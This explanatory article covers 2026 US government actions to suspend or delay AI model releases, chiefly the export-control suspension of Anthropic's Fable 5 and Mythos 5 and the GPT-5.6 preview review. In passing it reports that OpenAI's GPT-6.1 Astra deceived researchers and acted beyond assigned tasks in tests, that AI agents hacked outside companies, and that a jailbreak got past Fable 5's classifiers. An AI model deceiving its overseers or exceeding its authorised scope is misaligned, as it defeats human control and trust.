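# Government control of AI compute and model releases: case-by-case intervention compared with published standards

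## How governments came to hold back AI models

Government control of AI releases is a state's power to delay, restrict or withdraw an artificial intelligence model that a company wants to offer to the public. The US government hardly used this power before 2026. That year it issued an order that led Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, to take two models out of use. It also asked OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, to release a model only to selected customers, and wrote a review procedure that it did not make public. The European Union and several US states instead put their criteria into published laws. Governments can also act earlier, by controlling the chips and computing power ("compute") that developers need to train a model.

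### Models, releases, safeguards and jailbreaks

The models at issue are frontier models, which are general-purpose systems at or near the highest capability of their time. A model may lose that status within months as more capable ones appear.

Release means making a model available to users outside its developer. A company can run the model on its own servers and sell access, which it can later cut off. It can also publish the weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, for anyone to download, but nobody can recall them once copies exist. A limited preview, open only to selected organisations, falls between secrecy and general release.

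A safeguard is any measure a developer takes to stop people from using a model for harm, such as training it to refuse certain requests, filtering prompts and answers, or monitoring suspicious accounts. A jailbreak is a way of prompting that gets past safeguards. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) separates narrow jailbreaks, which extract some forbidden help in specific circumstances, from universal ones, which unlock a wide range of capabilities. The company says every safeguard in the industry is vulnerable to narrow jailbreaks. If that is right, the existence of a jailbreak cannot be the test for withdrawing a model, because every model would fail it. Anthropic had an interest in making this argument, since it was contesting an order against its own models at the time.

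### The agencies

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) is the US Commerce Department's export-control office. Export controls are legal restrictions on passing goods, software or technology to foreign countries or foreign nationals. Chips are a more familiar target than AI models. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) describes Commerce approvals covering nearly 880,000 chips for Chinese buyers, and the addition in November of seven South-East Asian companies to the Entity List, which names foreign parties that need a licence to receive US technology. Export controls can also apply to foreign nationals inside the United States, including a developer's own staff.

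The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), also part of the Commerce Department, tests models, often before release, under voluntary agreements with developers, but it cannot stop a release. In June 2026, officials told it to pause its public reports on the models it reviews, according to a Wall Street Journal report that Gizmodo summarised.

Executive Order 14409, which President Donald Trump signed in June 2026, lets the director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decide which models count as "covered frontier models" for government review. The NSA gathers electronic intelligence and protects government systems. The law firm Ropes & Gray (2026) noted the choice of an intelligence agency over a civilian regulator. The European Commission's AI Office supervises providers of general-purpose models under the EU AI Act. The office can demand documents and evaluate models, and the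 Commission can fine providers that break the rules.

### Why Washington began to review models

On his first day back in office, in January 2025, Trump rescinded the executive order on AI safety that Joe Biden had signed in 2023, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026). This ended a scheme for the Commerce Department to collect the results of red-team tests, in which experts attack a model to find its weaknesses. Just Security's *The Mythos Recall and Washington's Missing AI Safety Playbook* counts that scheme among the tools for spotting the risks that alarmed the administration a year later. The administration's approach in this period was only loosely "hands-off". The scholar Alondra Nelson, cited in the same essay, argued that it had moved AI regulation into trade restrictions, industrial policy and immigration controls.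 Still, no federal body was deciding which models could go on sale.

On 7 April 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model that it did not plan to make generally available. Anthropic wrote in *Project Glasswing* (2026) that the model can surpass all but the most skilled people at finding and exploiting software flaws. The company reported thousands of serious vulnerabilities, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One, in the security-focused operating system OpenBSD, had gone unnoticed for 27 years and let an attacker crash a machine just by connecting to it. Another, in the video software FFmpeg, was in a line of code that automated tools had run five million times without detecting the flaw. These are a developer's claims about its own product, though Anthropic published technical details of some flaws that maintainers had already patched.

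Anthropic gave Mythos Preview to eleven outside launch partners, among them Apple, Google, Microsoft and JPMorganChase, and to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software. It promised up to $100 million in usage credits. Anthropic reasoned that the same capabilities would soon spread, perhaps to less careful users, so defenders needed to find and patch software flaws first. Wider release of models of this class would have to wait for safeguards that could block their most dangerous outputs.

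The White House soon began to decide who else could have the model. The blogger thezvi recounts in *The AI Ad-Hoc Prior Restraint Era Begins* that Anthropic wanted to give more companies access, the administration refused, and Anthropic complied although the legal basis was doubtful. In early May, Google, Microsoft and Elon Musk's xAI agreed to give the government early access to their models for testing through CAISI, according to the Washington Examiner's *Big Tech companies agree to share AI models with US government* (2026). Within days, CAISI's web page about the new testing deals was gone. A source told Axios, in *AI executive action stalled by infighting* (2026), that staff were told to remove it and given no explanation.

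An early draft of the executive order required a 90-day review before release, The Next Web reported, and Trump called off a planned signing on 21 May because he was concerned that the order could weaken America's competitive advantage. The version he signed on 2 June makes the review voluntary and limits it to 30 days.

The best-supported explanation for the shift is that officials saw a model that might break into important systems and had no procedure for dealing with it. The order fits this explanation, since its benchmark measures only cyber capabilities. The New York Times, as summarised by thezvi, attributed part of the shift to David Sacks giving up his AI duties, which passed to chief of staff Susie Wiles and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent. Bessent was already close to the Mythos rollout because large US banks planned to use the model, according to Axios' *Anthropic-U.S. battle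 highlights AI power struggle*.

A less flattering explanation is that the administration was retaliating against Anthropic, which had quarrelled with the Pentagon over the use of Claude for autonomous weapons and domestic surveillance. Froman, in *Myths, Fables, and Hard Truths About AI Governance*, lists that quarrel among the rival explanations for the June action against Anthropic's models. The quarrel may well have influenced that decision, but it does not explain the wider shift well, because two weeks later the government also asked OpenAI, which had no comparable dispute with the Pentagon, to hold back a model. The widely reported break-ins by AI agents at outside companies cannot explain the shift either, because the companies disclosed them only from July onwards.

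### When a company holds back its own model

In April, Anthropic limited Mythos Preview to a few users and could lift the restriction whenever it chose. By May, the model still had few users because the White House had refused an expansion.

GPT-6.1 Astra is a clearer case of a company itself deciding to hold back a model. OpenAI had planned to launch it in October 2026 but cancelled the release. *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* (Gangwar, 2026) reported, citing the Wall Street Journal, that in internal tests the model had failed to follow instructions, tried to deceive researchers and acted beyond its assigned tasks. OpenAI put it more mildly, saying the model was not as good as it wanted at "staying within scope and authorization" or at telling users what work it had done, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping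 Prior Release* (2026). Neither account mentions a government order. OpenAI chose the test and judged the result, and it released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, on 17 November.

Other developers made comparable choices that autumn. Google first made Gemini 4 Argon available to vetted cybersecurity partners, according to Business Today's *Gemini 4 Argon is built for longer work tasks*. On 30 November Anthropic delayed the initial training of its next model by at least six weeks. It is less certain whether Anthropic also paused releases. *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, an Associated Press story carried by WPXI, mentions only the training delay, while *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, a CNN story carried by Scripps News, also reports a pause in the general release of new advanced models.

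Restraint of this kind has to withstand commercial incentives to launch fast, which Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, described to Axios as extremely strong.

Stan (2026) reports in *The US government asks OpenAI to slow its next model's release* that the administration asked OpenAI to stagger the release of GPT-5.6 and approve access customer by customer. OpenAI carried out the restriction, but at the government's request, so the episode counts as government action.

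### Chronology, April to December 2026

- 7 April: Anthropic limited Mythos Preview to selected defenders.
- 5 May: News broke that Google, Microsoft and xAI had agreed to testing through CAISI.
- 21 May: Trump called off the signing of the stricter draft order.
- 2 June: Trump signed Executive Order 14409.
- 12 June: The government barred foreign nationals from Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and Anthropic disabled both for everyone.
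- 26 June: OpenAI confined its limited release of GPT-5.6 to the United States, as AFP's *OpenAI restricts limited release of new model to US only* (2026) reported.
- 8 July: AFP's *OpenAI to launch new model after US freeze* (2026) carried the announcement of a public release for the next day.
- 21 July: OpenAI disclosed that its AI had hacked the AI company Hugging Face, the first disclosure of this kind in KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model*.
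- 30 July: Anthropic disclosed that Claude had hacked three organisations.
- 4 August: The White House took companies through its finished review framework, which it did not plan to publish, according to Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026).
- 3 September: OpenAI began a phased rollout of GPT-6 Astra, as Ruberry (2026), in *OpenAI begins phased rollout of GPT-6 Astra model*, reported.
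- 18 September: Google disclosed that Gemini had hacked three companies in May, KTVU notes.
- 28 September: News broke that OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra.
- 30 September: Google announced Gemini 4 Argon for vetted partners.
- 6 October: Anthropic introduced three tiers of access for security professionals.
- 17 November: OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra.
- 30 November: Anthropic announced its training delay.
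- 3 December: Signatories of a White House accord on AI agreed to hire external auditors by the end of the month, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026).
- 4 December: Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *The strongest AI bills yet*, counted three serious federal bills that would let the government block dangerous models.

### Published and binding are separate properties

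Whether people can read the criteria in advance is one matter, and whether a developer must obey them is another. All four combinations exist.

| | Criteria unpublished | Criteria published |
|---|---|---|
| Binding | The June 2026 order against Anthropic | The EU AI Act |
| Voluntary | The framework under Executive Order 14409 | Company safety frameworks |

The June order took effect immediately, and Anthropic said the letter gave no specific details of the security concern. The law firm Greenberg Traurig called it the first known US use of export-control powers on a particular frontier model. Those powers rest on public law, but no developer could have looked up which property of a model would trigger their use.

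Executive Order 14409 is public, but the benchmark that determines which models it covers is classified. The order's text, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), includes a clause that it should not be read as authorizing mandatory licensing. The framework for the reviews is unclassified, but an official quoted in Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026) said this "doesn't mean we are going to broadcast them to everyone". According to sources who described the framework to Axios for *Scoop* (2026), it does not clearly define "state-of-the-art" or a national security risk.

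The EU AI Act, by contrast, sets out legal duties and penalties in a public text. Several US states also have binding public laws, which Tam, in *United States*, contrasts with the federal government's preference for voluntary measures.

Company frameworks are public promises. Help Net Security's *GPT-6.1 Terra meets OpenAI's Critical cyber threshold* (2026) explains the "Critical" level for cybersecurity in OpenAI's Preparedness Framework. A model reaches this level if, with tools and no human involved, it can find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many well-defended real systems, or if it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on a hardened target given only a high-level goal. The framework then calls for OpenAI to halt further development until it has specified adequate safeguards. OpenAI placed both GPT-6 Astra and the cheaper GPT-6.1 Terra at this level and still released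 them, with protections. OpenAI judges its own compliance with the framework and can rewrite it.

Government requests can also be binding to different degrees. Anthropic gave way over Mythos Preview, although nobody could clearly identify the legal basis for the government's intervention. Jessica Tillipman, a procurement law specialist quoted by thezvi, argued that Washington can achieve much of the effect of a mandate by making cooperation on testing a condition of federal contracts. Hashim and colleagues went further and described a bill to license advanced models as, in effect, formalising the administration's existing approach. That journalistic reading conflicts with the wording of the order, but it fits what happened to Mythos Preview and GPT-5.6.

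### Seven questions for a comparison

In case-by-case intervention, a government decides about one model without having published its criteria beforehand. Under published standards, anyone can read the criteria, procedure and consequences before officials apply them. The two approaches can differ on seven points.

1. Which models does the control catch? The trigger can be a number, such as the compute that went into training, or an official's judgement of a model's capability.
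2. What do the testers look for? Executive Order 14409 stops at cyber capabilities. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had called for mandatory tests on biological weapons, loss of control and automated AI research as well, Just Security notes.
3. How long does it take? The order's review runs for up to 30 days; Anthropic had 90 minutes to take its models down, according to sources who spoke to Axios.
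4. Who has access meanwhile? Under the order, developers and the government together choose the "trusted partners" who see a model early.
5. What reasons does the government give, and to whom? A developer needs the evidence in order to repair a fault, and outsiders need enough of it to judge whether the decision was sound.
6. What appeal exists? A clause in the order denies that it creates any right that a party could enforce against the government in court.
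7. How does a restriction end? Unless someone states the exit condition, a developer cannot tell which repair would satisfy the government, and its customers cannot tell whether to wait or to switch.

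## Withdrawing a model already in use: the suspension of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5

### From launch to shutdown

On Tuesday 9 June 2026, a week after Trump signed Executive Order 14409, Anthropic released two versions of the same model. Claude Fable 5 went to the general public. Claude Mythos 5, which has fewer safeguards, went to a small group of partners in Project Glasswing, through which Anthropic had already shared Mythos Preview. Fable 5 relied partly on classifiers, smaller AI systems that check each exchange and block requests that look like preparation for a cyberattack. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the company set them to block many harmless requests too, so that someone who got slightly past them would still not reach anything dangerous.

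Sources on Anthropic's side say officials knew about the launch in advance. A source close to the company, quoted in Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026), said it had notified the government several times and heard no objection. Two days later, a source in Axios' *AI+* (2026) said officials had explicitly approved the release. If they did, they reversed their decision within three days.

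On Thursday 11 June, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, told Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent that Amazon researchers had found a jailbreak for Fable 5. The jailbreak had led the model to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how an attacker could exploit one. Amazon is one of Anthropic's largest investors. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) reports that Jassy mentioned the finding on a White House call about something else, and that officials referred him to Bessent. He also told Bessent that he was worried about the cyber capabilities of every frontier model, including those from other developers. A person quoted in *Inside the whirlwind 24 hours* (Cai and Haslett, 2026) said instead that Amazon was responding to a request for feedback. Axios reported that at least five other companies had called officials by Friday morning.

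The 90-minute deadline mentioned in many accounts of the next day ran from a telephone call, not from the written order. According to an Anthropic source, officials called at 1 p.m. Eastern time on Friday 12 June and gave the company 90 minutes to take both models down because of an unspecified "national security threat". Anthropic did not comply in that time. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, contested the demand in three calls with senior officials, including Bessent and Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. Lutnick's letter arrived at 5:21 p.m. In *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*, the programmer Willison (2026) published the log of a script that queried Fable 5 about once a minute. His access ended at 9:59 p.m., about nine hours after the call and more than four and a half hours after the letter.

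In the letter, Lutnick required Anthropic to obtain a licence before giving any foreign national access to either model, anywhere in the world. The requirement covered the company's own foreign employees, and Lutnick threatened criminal and civil penalties. Lawyers call this an "is-informed" letter, which privately notifies one company that it needs a licence. Jeffrey Kessler, who heads BIS, later told a House committee that the letter had not gone through an interagency review and did not need one, according to S&P Global (2026). Lawyers disagree about whether export-control law covers remote access to a model.

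American users could lawfully have kept both models, but Anthropic shut everyone out because it had no reliable way to check nationality in real time. Export controls sort people by citizenship, which is a poor proxy for the danger that officials described. An American criminal could have kept Fable 5 while an allied government's security team lost it. The letter nevertheless led to the complete withdrawal that officials had asked for in the first call.

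### The government's case and Anthropic's reply

Lutnick's formal reason was that military-intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern might obtain the models, according to *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence*, a Reuters report in the Miami Herald. Bloomberg's reporters also saw the letter and concluded that he had given no basis for why the restrictions were necessary (News Times, *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models*, 2026). These accounts are compatible because Lutnick named the type of risk that the export rules address but did not set out the evidence for it.

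Officials did say elsewhere what they relied on, but they credited different agencies with the technical check. A White House official told Cai and Haslett that the administration had checked Amazon's findings with the NSA and felt it had "proof". Kessler told the House committee that the order "wasn't based on a phone call" but on an evaluation of the risks of spreading the model. When members asked whether BIS had done that evaluation itself, he pointed to CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing centre.

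Officials also pointed to Anthropic's behaviour. In Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*, a senior official accused the company of "recklessness". Several sources told the broadcaster that the government had made clear beforehand that this release would be the first test of the new executive order. Another official told Politico that export controls were a last resort "after begging them for hours to work with us", according to IAPP, an association of privacy professionals. People close to Anthropic deny that the company refused to fix anything and say that officials gave it no details to work with. The two sides also disagree about how hard it was to reach Amodei by telephone.

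Mythos had already strained trust between the administration and Anthropic. Herrera and Nolan, drawing partly on the Washington Post, report that the administration approved 111 organisations for access and that Anthropic later added about 50 more. One of the additions was a South Korean telecommunications firm that officials suspected of ties to China. Anthropic says it cut the firm off quickly when the government asked. Axios' *They screwed us* (2026) reports that the administration had threatened export controls over the matter a couple of weeks before the Amazon report. Albergotti's *White House’s export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access* (2026) cites a single unnamed source who said officials suspected a China-linked group of having used Mythos.

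The Post also reported that the NSA had been pressing for emergency export controls before Fable 5 came out. If that is correct, the jailbreak prompted the order but was only part of the reason for it, and even a complete fix might not have met the government's concerns.

In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic argued that the order had little basis, describing the vulnerabilities as minor and previously known. It said nobody had found a universal jailbreak, despite thousands of hours of attempts to break the safeguards before launch, in which the US government and Britain's AI Security Institute took part. Its later tests found that Claude Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 could all identify the same vulnerabilities, and that eight models, including the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could produce the same demonstration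 of an exploit. On this evidence, attackers could still get elsewhere whatever the suspension took away.

Outside experts mostly agreed. Katie Moussouris, who runs Luta Security, read Amazon's report and told Axios that the government's response "seems way out of line" with its contents. More than 80 cybersecurity executives and specialists signed an open letter asking the administration to lift the restrictions, which they argued had taken the best tools away from defenders.

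Much of the dispute is about which capabilities the bypass exposed. Administration officials told Fox Business that it had given access to the full cyber abilities of Anthropic's more advanced model. Anthropic says it exposed no capability that only a Mythos-class model has. These statements cannot both be true. Anthropic's is better supported, because the company named the models that could do the same work, so others can repeat the comparison. But Anthropic ran those tests itself, and it also gave Moussouris the report.

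Officials also have an argument that holds even if Anthropic is right about the output. A bypass that yields little may still show that the barrier is weaker than the company promised, and Anthropic itself considered the model too dangerous for general release without one. On this view, it matters less that weaker models can match one result. An administration official told Axios that other companies' models posed no comparable threat because they fell short of the bar Mythos had set, and that any model at that level would have to go through the administration. This was the closest anyone in government came to stating a trigger for intervention, but the official spoke anonymously, after the order, and gave no measurement.

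Anthropic wrote that government should be able to block unsafe releases through a statutory process that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts".

### How the suspension ended

Anthropic's senior technical staff were in Washington by Sunday 14 June and met Commerce officials the next day. Herrera and Nolan report that the talks had reached an impasse by Tuesday. Part of the difficulty was that officials had proposed several different remedies. In the letter, Lutnick gave Anthropic only one option, to apply for an individual licence. By phone, officials had told Anthropic to fix the jailbreak or withdraw the models. According to press accounts, they then insisted on safeguards that nobody could bypass, which security experts say no developer knows how to build. A source familiar with the administration's thinking told Axios that, without perfect safeguards, a change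 of attitude might be enough, so that "everyone feels safe, secure and happy".

Lutnick first relaxed the suspension on 26 June, writing that Anthropic could again supply Mythos 5 to the organisations named in an annex. Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (2026) put these at more than 100 US companies and agencies. Foreign employees of those organisations and of Anthropic could also use the model. Lutnick did not mention Fable 5. Mythos 5 therefore returned first, although it had fewer safeguards than Fable 5, the model whose safeguards Amazon's researchers had broken. That order makes sense if officials were by then focused more on controlling who used a model than on how well it resisted jailbreaks.

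Lutnick kept the right to change the list "at any time", according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). Axios could not find out how Anthropic had resolved the original concerns. Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) noted that every organisation on the list was American, although the order had also cut off cyber defenders in partner countries.

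On 30 June Lutnick withdrew the controls altogether. He based the decision on three commitments, which Sobhan (2026), in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*, lists from a copy of the letter seen by Reuters:

- Anthropic would proactively detect and address security risks.
- It would work with the government on protocols for Mythos, Fable and future models.
- It would report malicious activity to the government.

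Anthropic had also trained a new classifier against the behaviour in Amazon's report, and says that it blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases. When Fable 5 blocks a request, it notifies the user and passes the request to the older Opus 4.8. The new classifier stops harmless coding and debugging work more often than the old one did. CAISI's researchers tested the old and new safeguards and, by Anthropic's account, agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong".

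Anthropic also promised to give government testers earlier access to its most advanced models and their safeguards, assign staff to work with them, and set aside computing power for government research. The company had good reason to settle. It had filed confidentially for a stock-market listing, and Bove (2026), in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, noted that the risk of the government shutting down its models again could hinder the listing.

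Sources give the length of the suspension as either 18 or 19 days because they count to different events, and neither figure applies to everyone who lost access. Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026), a law firm's analysis, counts 18 days from the order on 12 June to its withdrawal on 30 June. McCann's *Anthropic Restores Fable 5 and Mythos* (2026) counts 19 days to 1 July, when users could open Fable 5 again.

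| Users | Licence requirement ended | Access returned |
|---|---|---|
| Listed US organisations (Mythos 5) | 26 June | From 26 June, as Anthropic reconnected them |
| General users (Fable 5) | 30 June | 1 July on Anthropic's own services; cloud providers to follow |
| Foreign Glasswing partners (Mythos 5) | 30 June | Still under discussion with the government on 30 June |

After 30 June Anthropic no longer needed a licence to serve its foreign partners, but it continued to coordinate with the government and seek the government's agreement on which of them could have Mythos 5.

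### Could another developer work out the exit condition?

An exit condition is what a developer must show for the government to lift a restriction. If another company received the same letter, it would try to infer from Anthropic's actions what had satisfied the Commerce Department.

The classifier is the most concrete item, but Anthropic reported the 99% figure as a result, and no official presented it as a pass mark. Another developer could not tell whether 95% would have been enough. The figure also concerns a single technique. Testers might have a different jailbreak the week after a company blocked the first, and the company could not tell from the settlement whether the government would then start again.

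If CAISI found both the old and new safeguards extraordinarily strong, its verdict cannot explain why the government lifted the controls on 30 June after imposing them on 12 June. CAISI may have drawn distinctions that Anthropic left out of its summary. But competitors have only the summary, and "extraordinarily strong" is too vague for them to use as a target.

Lutnick's three commitments describe how a company should behave, so testing a model cannot establish that the company has met them. Spencer Fane observes that their specific terms remain undisclosed and that they bind only Anthropic. The first is to detect and address security risks, which any large developer would claim to do already. Lutnick explained publicly that BIS had evaluated the "diversion risks now presented" by the two models, but he did not say what had changed since his first letter. Fox Business' *Trump administration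 lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* noted that it was not immediately clear which changes or assurances had persuaded officials.

The Commerce Department also kept the power to reimpose the controls, "should circumstances change" or should Anthropic break its commitments. It is normal for a safety regulator to keep the power to act again, but the first ground is too vague because Lutnick did not say which circumstances he had in mind. A new jailbreak or a new suspicion about a foreign customer might qualify. Without a definition, Anthropic cannot guard against the controls returning, even if it keeps its commitments.

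The sensible lesson for other developers is to take a model offline at the government's first call and argue afterwards. A source familiar with the government's thinking told Axios that the order would never have happened if Anthropic had moved to fix the problem or pause access. Kessler told the House committee that companies now knew BIS had "tools at our disposal" if they did not follow the path in the executive order. Complying immediately might shorten the time a dangerous flaw stays open, but it would also let the government remove a product with a telephone call, whether or not the finding behind the call was sound. Axios warned that the future of AI might depend more on "who can get the government's attention first" than on rules.

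In the government's defence, it had no established measure to cite on 12 June. Anthropic says the industry has no agreed way to grade jailbreaks, and it began drafting one with Amazon, Microsoft and Google only after the order. Officials facing a first case could reasonably have wanted room for judgement, and they settled it in less than three weeks. This defence is much weaker for 30 June, because by then the Commerce Department had decided what was good enough in one case and could have published the test it applied, with any sensitive details removed.

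Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) suggests that BIS could publish a control under the existing classification 0Y521, a holding category in the export rules, once it knows which technical properties concern it. Developers would then all know which thresholds worry the government. Kessler seemed unpersuaded by the general case for rules. He told the committee that he did not think more regulation "equates to more national security".

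### The grounding of the Boeing 737 MAX

In aviation, a regulator stopped a product in an emergency and later published what the manufacturer and its customers had to do to bring it back. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which certifies aircraft in the United States, grounded the Boeing 737 MAX on 13 March 2019. Two of the aircraft had crashed within five months, in Indonesia and Ethiopia, killing 346 people. In both crashes, a flight-control program called MCAS had repeatedly pushed the nose down because of readings from one faulty sensor.

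The FAA grounded the aircraft on incomplete evidence. China and the European Union had already acted, but on 12 March the FAA still maintained that it had no basis for a grounding. It changed its position a day later, citing evidence from the crash site and refined satellite data that suggested a link between the two accidents. The emergency order took effect immediately and did not list any repairs. Up to this point, the case resembles the events of June 2026.

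The FAA handled the return to service differently. On 3 August 2020 it proposed an airworthiness directive, which is a binding instruction to the operators of an aircraft type, and invited public comment for 45 days. The directive would require airlines to install new flight-control software that compares two sensors and limits how often MCAS can act. Airlines would also have to update the cockpit displays, revise the flight manual, reroute some wiring in the tail, test the sensors and fly each aircraft without passengers before returning it to service. The FAA published pilot training requirements separately. It issued the final directive on 18 November 2020 and lifted the grounding the same day. Airlines could check an aircraft against the directive item by item and know when it complied.

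Clear criteria made the return to service easier to follow, but the process was only partly predictable. Boeing and its customers waited almost 17 months for the draft conditions, so they could not plan with confidence for most of the grounding either. Published standards had also failed to keep an unsafe aircraft out of service, since the 737 MAX was certified under them in 2017 with the defective program on board.

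The comparison also fails on timescale. The 737 MAX was grounded for 20 months, whereas Anthropic trained and deployed a new classifier within three weeks. The FAA's comment period alone lasted more than twice as long as the whole suspension of Fable 5. A government that copied the aviation procedure for AI models would keep many of them offline long after their developers had fixed them. Exit conditions for a model would be useful only if they existed before the emergency or if officials issued them in brief form with the order.

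A larger difference between aircraft and AI models is that a competitor's model may pose the same danger. Grounding the 737 MAX removed the danger because the defect was specific to that aircraft, but withdrawing an AI model protects the public only while attackers cannot get the same help from another one. Anthropic's tests suggest that they already could, at least for the work in Amazon's report. Other models may not have matched the full capabilities of Mythos in June, but the lawyer Forrest (2026), in *When Models Are so Capable They Can’t Be Released*, expects other developers to catch up. She adds that a recall after release will not always work, particularly for open models. An exit condition for a model should therefore take account of what other models are available, because a restriction that protects people in one month may achieve nothing a few months later, even if the restricted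 model has not changed.

Unlike a repaired aircraft, a repaired model also faces thousands of people looking for new ways to jailbreak it, so a list of completed repairs goes out of date. Conditions for a model would probably have to include both a test on the day of release and continuing obligations, such as how quickly the developer must fix a newly reported vulnerability. The commitments in Lutnick's letter of 30 June point in this direction, but they contain no deadlines that an outsider can read.

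None of these differences explains why the reasons for the June order stayed private. The FAA also had to act quickly, but it published its emergency order, with a summary of the evidence, the day it grounded the aircraft. Anthropic and journalists who had obtained copies of Lutnick's first letter made its contents public.

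## Delaying a model before release: GPT-5.6 and the 30-day review

Officials acted against Fable 5 three days after the public started using it. Executive Order 14409 sets out a way for them to see a model before anyone outside its developer has it. Two weeks after the action against Anthropic, the White House asked OpenAI to hold back a model in roughly this way, although the agencies had not yet written the procedure the order calls for.

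### The procedure in section 3

Section 3 of the order, printed in the Federal Register, required the Treasury, the NSA, and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which protects civilian government networks, to design the review within 60 days. They had to produce a benchmark for measuring a model's cyber capabilities and a voluntary framework for developers.

The procedure begins with the benchmark, which is classified, presumably to keep its contents from attackers and developers. The agencies also set the score at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The director of the NSA decides whether a model has reached that score, after consulting the National Cyber Director, the president's science adviser and the head of CISA. A developer can ask for this decision before the model is finished. Officials share their assessments with developers "as appropriate",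 so a company has no right to see its own score.

If the NSA designates the model, the developer can give the government access to it on terms that protect confidentiality and intellectual property. This access lasts for up to 30 days before the planned release to "other trusted partners", whom the developer and the government choose together. Under the order, this early access is meant to promote "secure innovation" and strengthen the cybersecurity of critical infrastructure.

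Under the order's wording, the 30-day period ends when the first outside partners receive the model, though press accounts often describe it as a wait before public release. Section 3 contains no step for general release and no limit on how long a model may stay with partners only. A developer that followed the procedure could therefore keep a finished model from the public for much longer than 30 days.

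The section ends with the clause against mandatory licensing, preclearance and permits. Whether the system works as licensing in practice is a separate legal dispute.

Some in the industry had wanted the May draft's 90 days cut to 14, according to the lobbying firm BGR. Sean Cooksey, a BGR managing director and former counsel to Vice President JD Vance, called the cut to 30 days a minor win for the technology industry in an order otherwise "substantially the same". The other notable change BGR found was that the signed order routes consultation with the head of the government's standards institute through Lutnick as Commerce Secretary. The May draft had named only the institute's head. Lutnick was discussing GPT-5.6 with OpenAI's chief executive three weeks after the order was signed.

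### Thirteen days in preview

GPT-5.6 is a family of three models: the flagship Sol, the mid-range Terra and the cheap Luna. Two White House offices, the Office of the National Cyber Director and the Office of Science and Technology Policy, asked OpenAI to limit the models' release, according to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026). Axios described this as the first time the US government had asked an American AI company to restrict a launch in advance.

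Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, spoke to Lutnick on Wednesday 24 June. A source told Axios that Lutnick wanted to be sure every relevant part of the government had tested and approved the model. The same day, Altman told staff that OpenAI would begin with a small group of partners, and the preview opened on Friday 26 June.

The government's stated reason for intervening was imprecise. A source told Axios that officials had acted because the model had "Mythos-like" capability. The classified benchmark was not due until 1 August, so they were comparing the model with another company's product. OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) reports results that partly support the comparison. On ExploitBench, a test of how well a model exploits software flaws, Sol was competitive with Mythos Preview while producing about a third as much output. In tests on the browsers Chromium and Firefox, it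 found bugs and the building blocks of an attack but did not assemble a complete working attack by itself. OpenAI concluded that Sol did not reach the "Critical" level in the company's own framework.

The restriction also covered the two smaller models. The case for delaying Terra was weaker because OpenAI described its general performance as comparable to that of GPT-5.5, which was already on sale. There was still some reason to delay it, because OpenAI also reported strong gains in cyber capability for all three models.

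OpenAI might have staged the launch to some extent anyway. It justified a phased release partly by saying that benchmarks cannot capture every way of misusing a model. But it attributed the limited preview to the government's request, and it objected to making such a process the "long-term default", saying this would keep the best tools from cyber defenders, foreign partners and others.

CAISI tested the model during the preview. OpenAI sent technical experts to Washington, where they stayed to answer questions. Roytburg and Nolan (2026) reported in *OpenAI agrees to stagger rollout of its most powerful model* that the company also planned two more weeks of tests by human experts. On Tuesday 7 July, a source told Axios that the administration had given OpenAI a green light. Late that night, OpenAI announced that all three models would launch on Thursday 9 July, and they did.

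A White House official disputed the description. "No such permission is required or granted," the official told Axios, and the timing and scope of a release were entirely up to the company. That is correct as a reading of the order, but it is harder to reconcile with what the company did. It said publicly that it would have preferred another process, then waited for the government's testing.

The preview lasted 13 days, about as long as Altman had told staff to expect. It burdened OpenAI's customers much less than a full 30-day review would have, and nobody lost a tool they were already using, as Fable 5's users had. Its benefit is harder to judge because CAISI's public reports were on pause, so outsiders could not learn from the government whether the tests had found anything OpenAI needed to fix.

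### Who approved the partners

The preview went to about 20 organisations that the government had approved, according to *GPT-5.6 Lands in Limbo*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI. OpenAI's announcement did not name the organisations.

OpenAI described the government's part in choosing the partners in three ways. In the public announcement, it wrote only that it had shared the partners' participation with the government. It told Roytburg and Nolan that it shared names and the government gave feedback, and that it expected to expand the list the following week. In an internal memo reported by The Information, Altman wrote that the government would be "approving access customer by customer".

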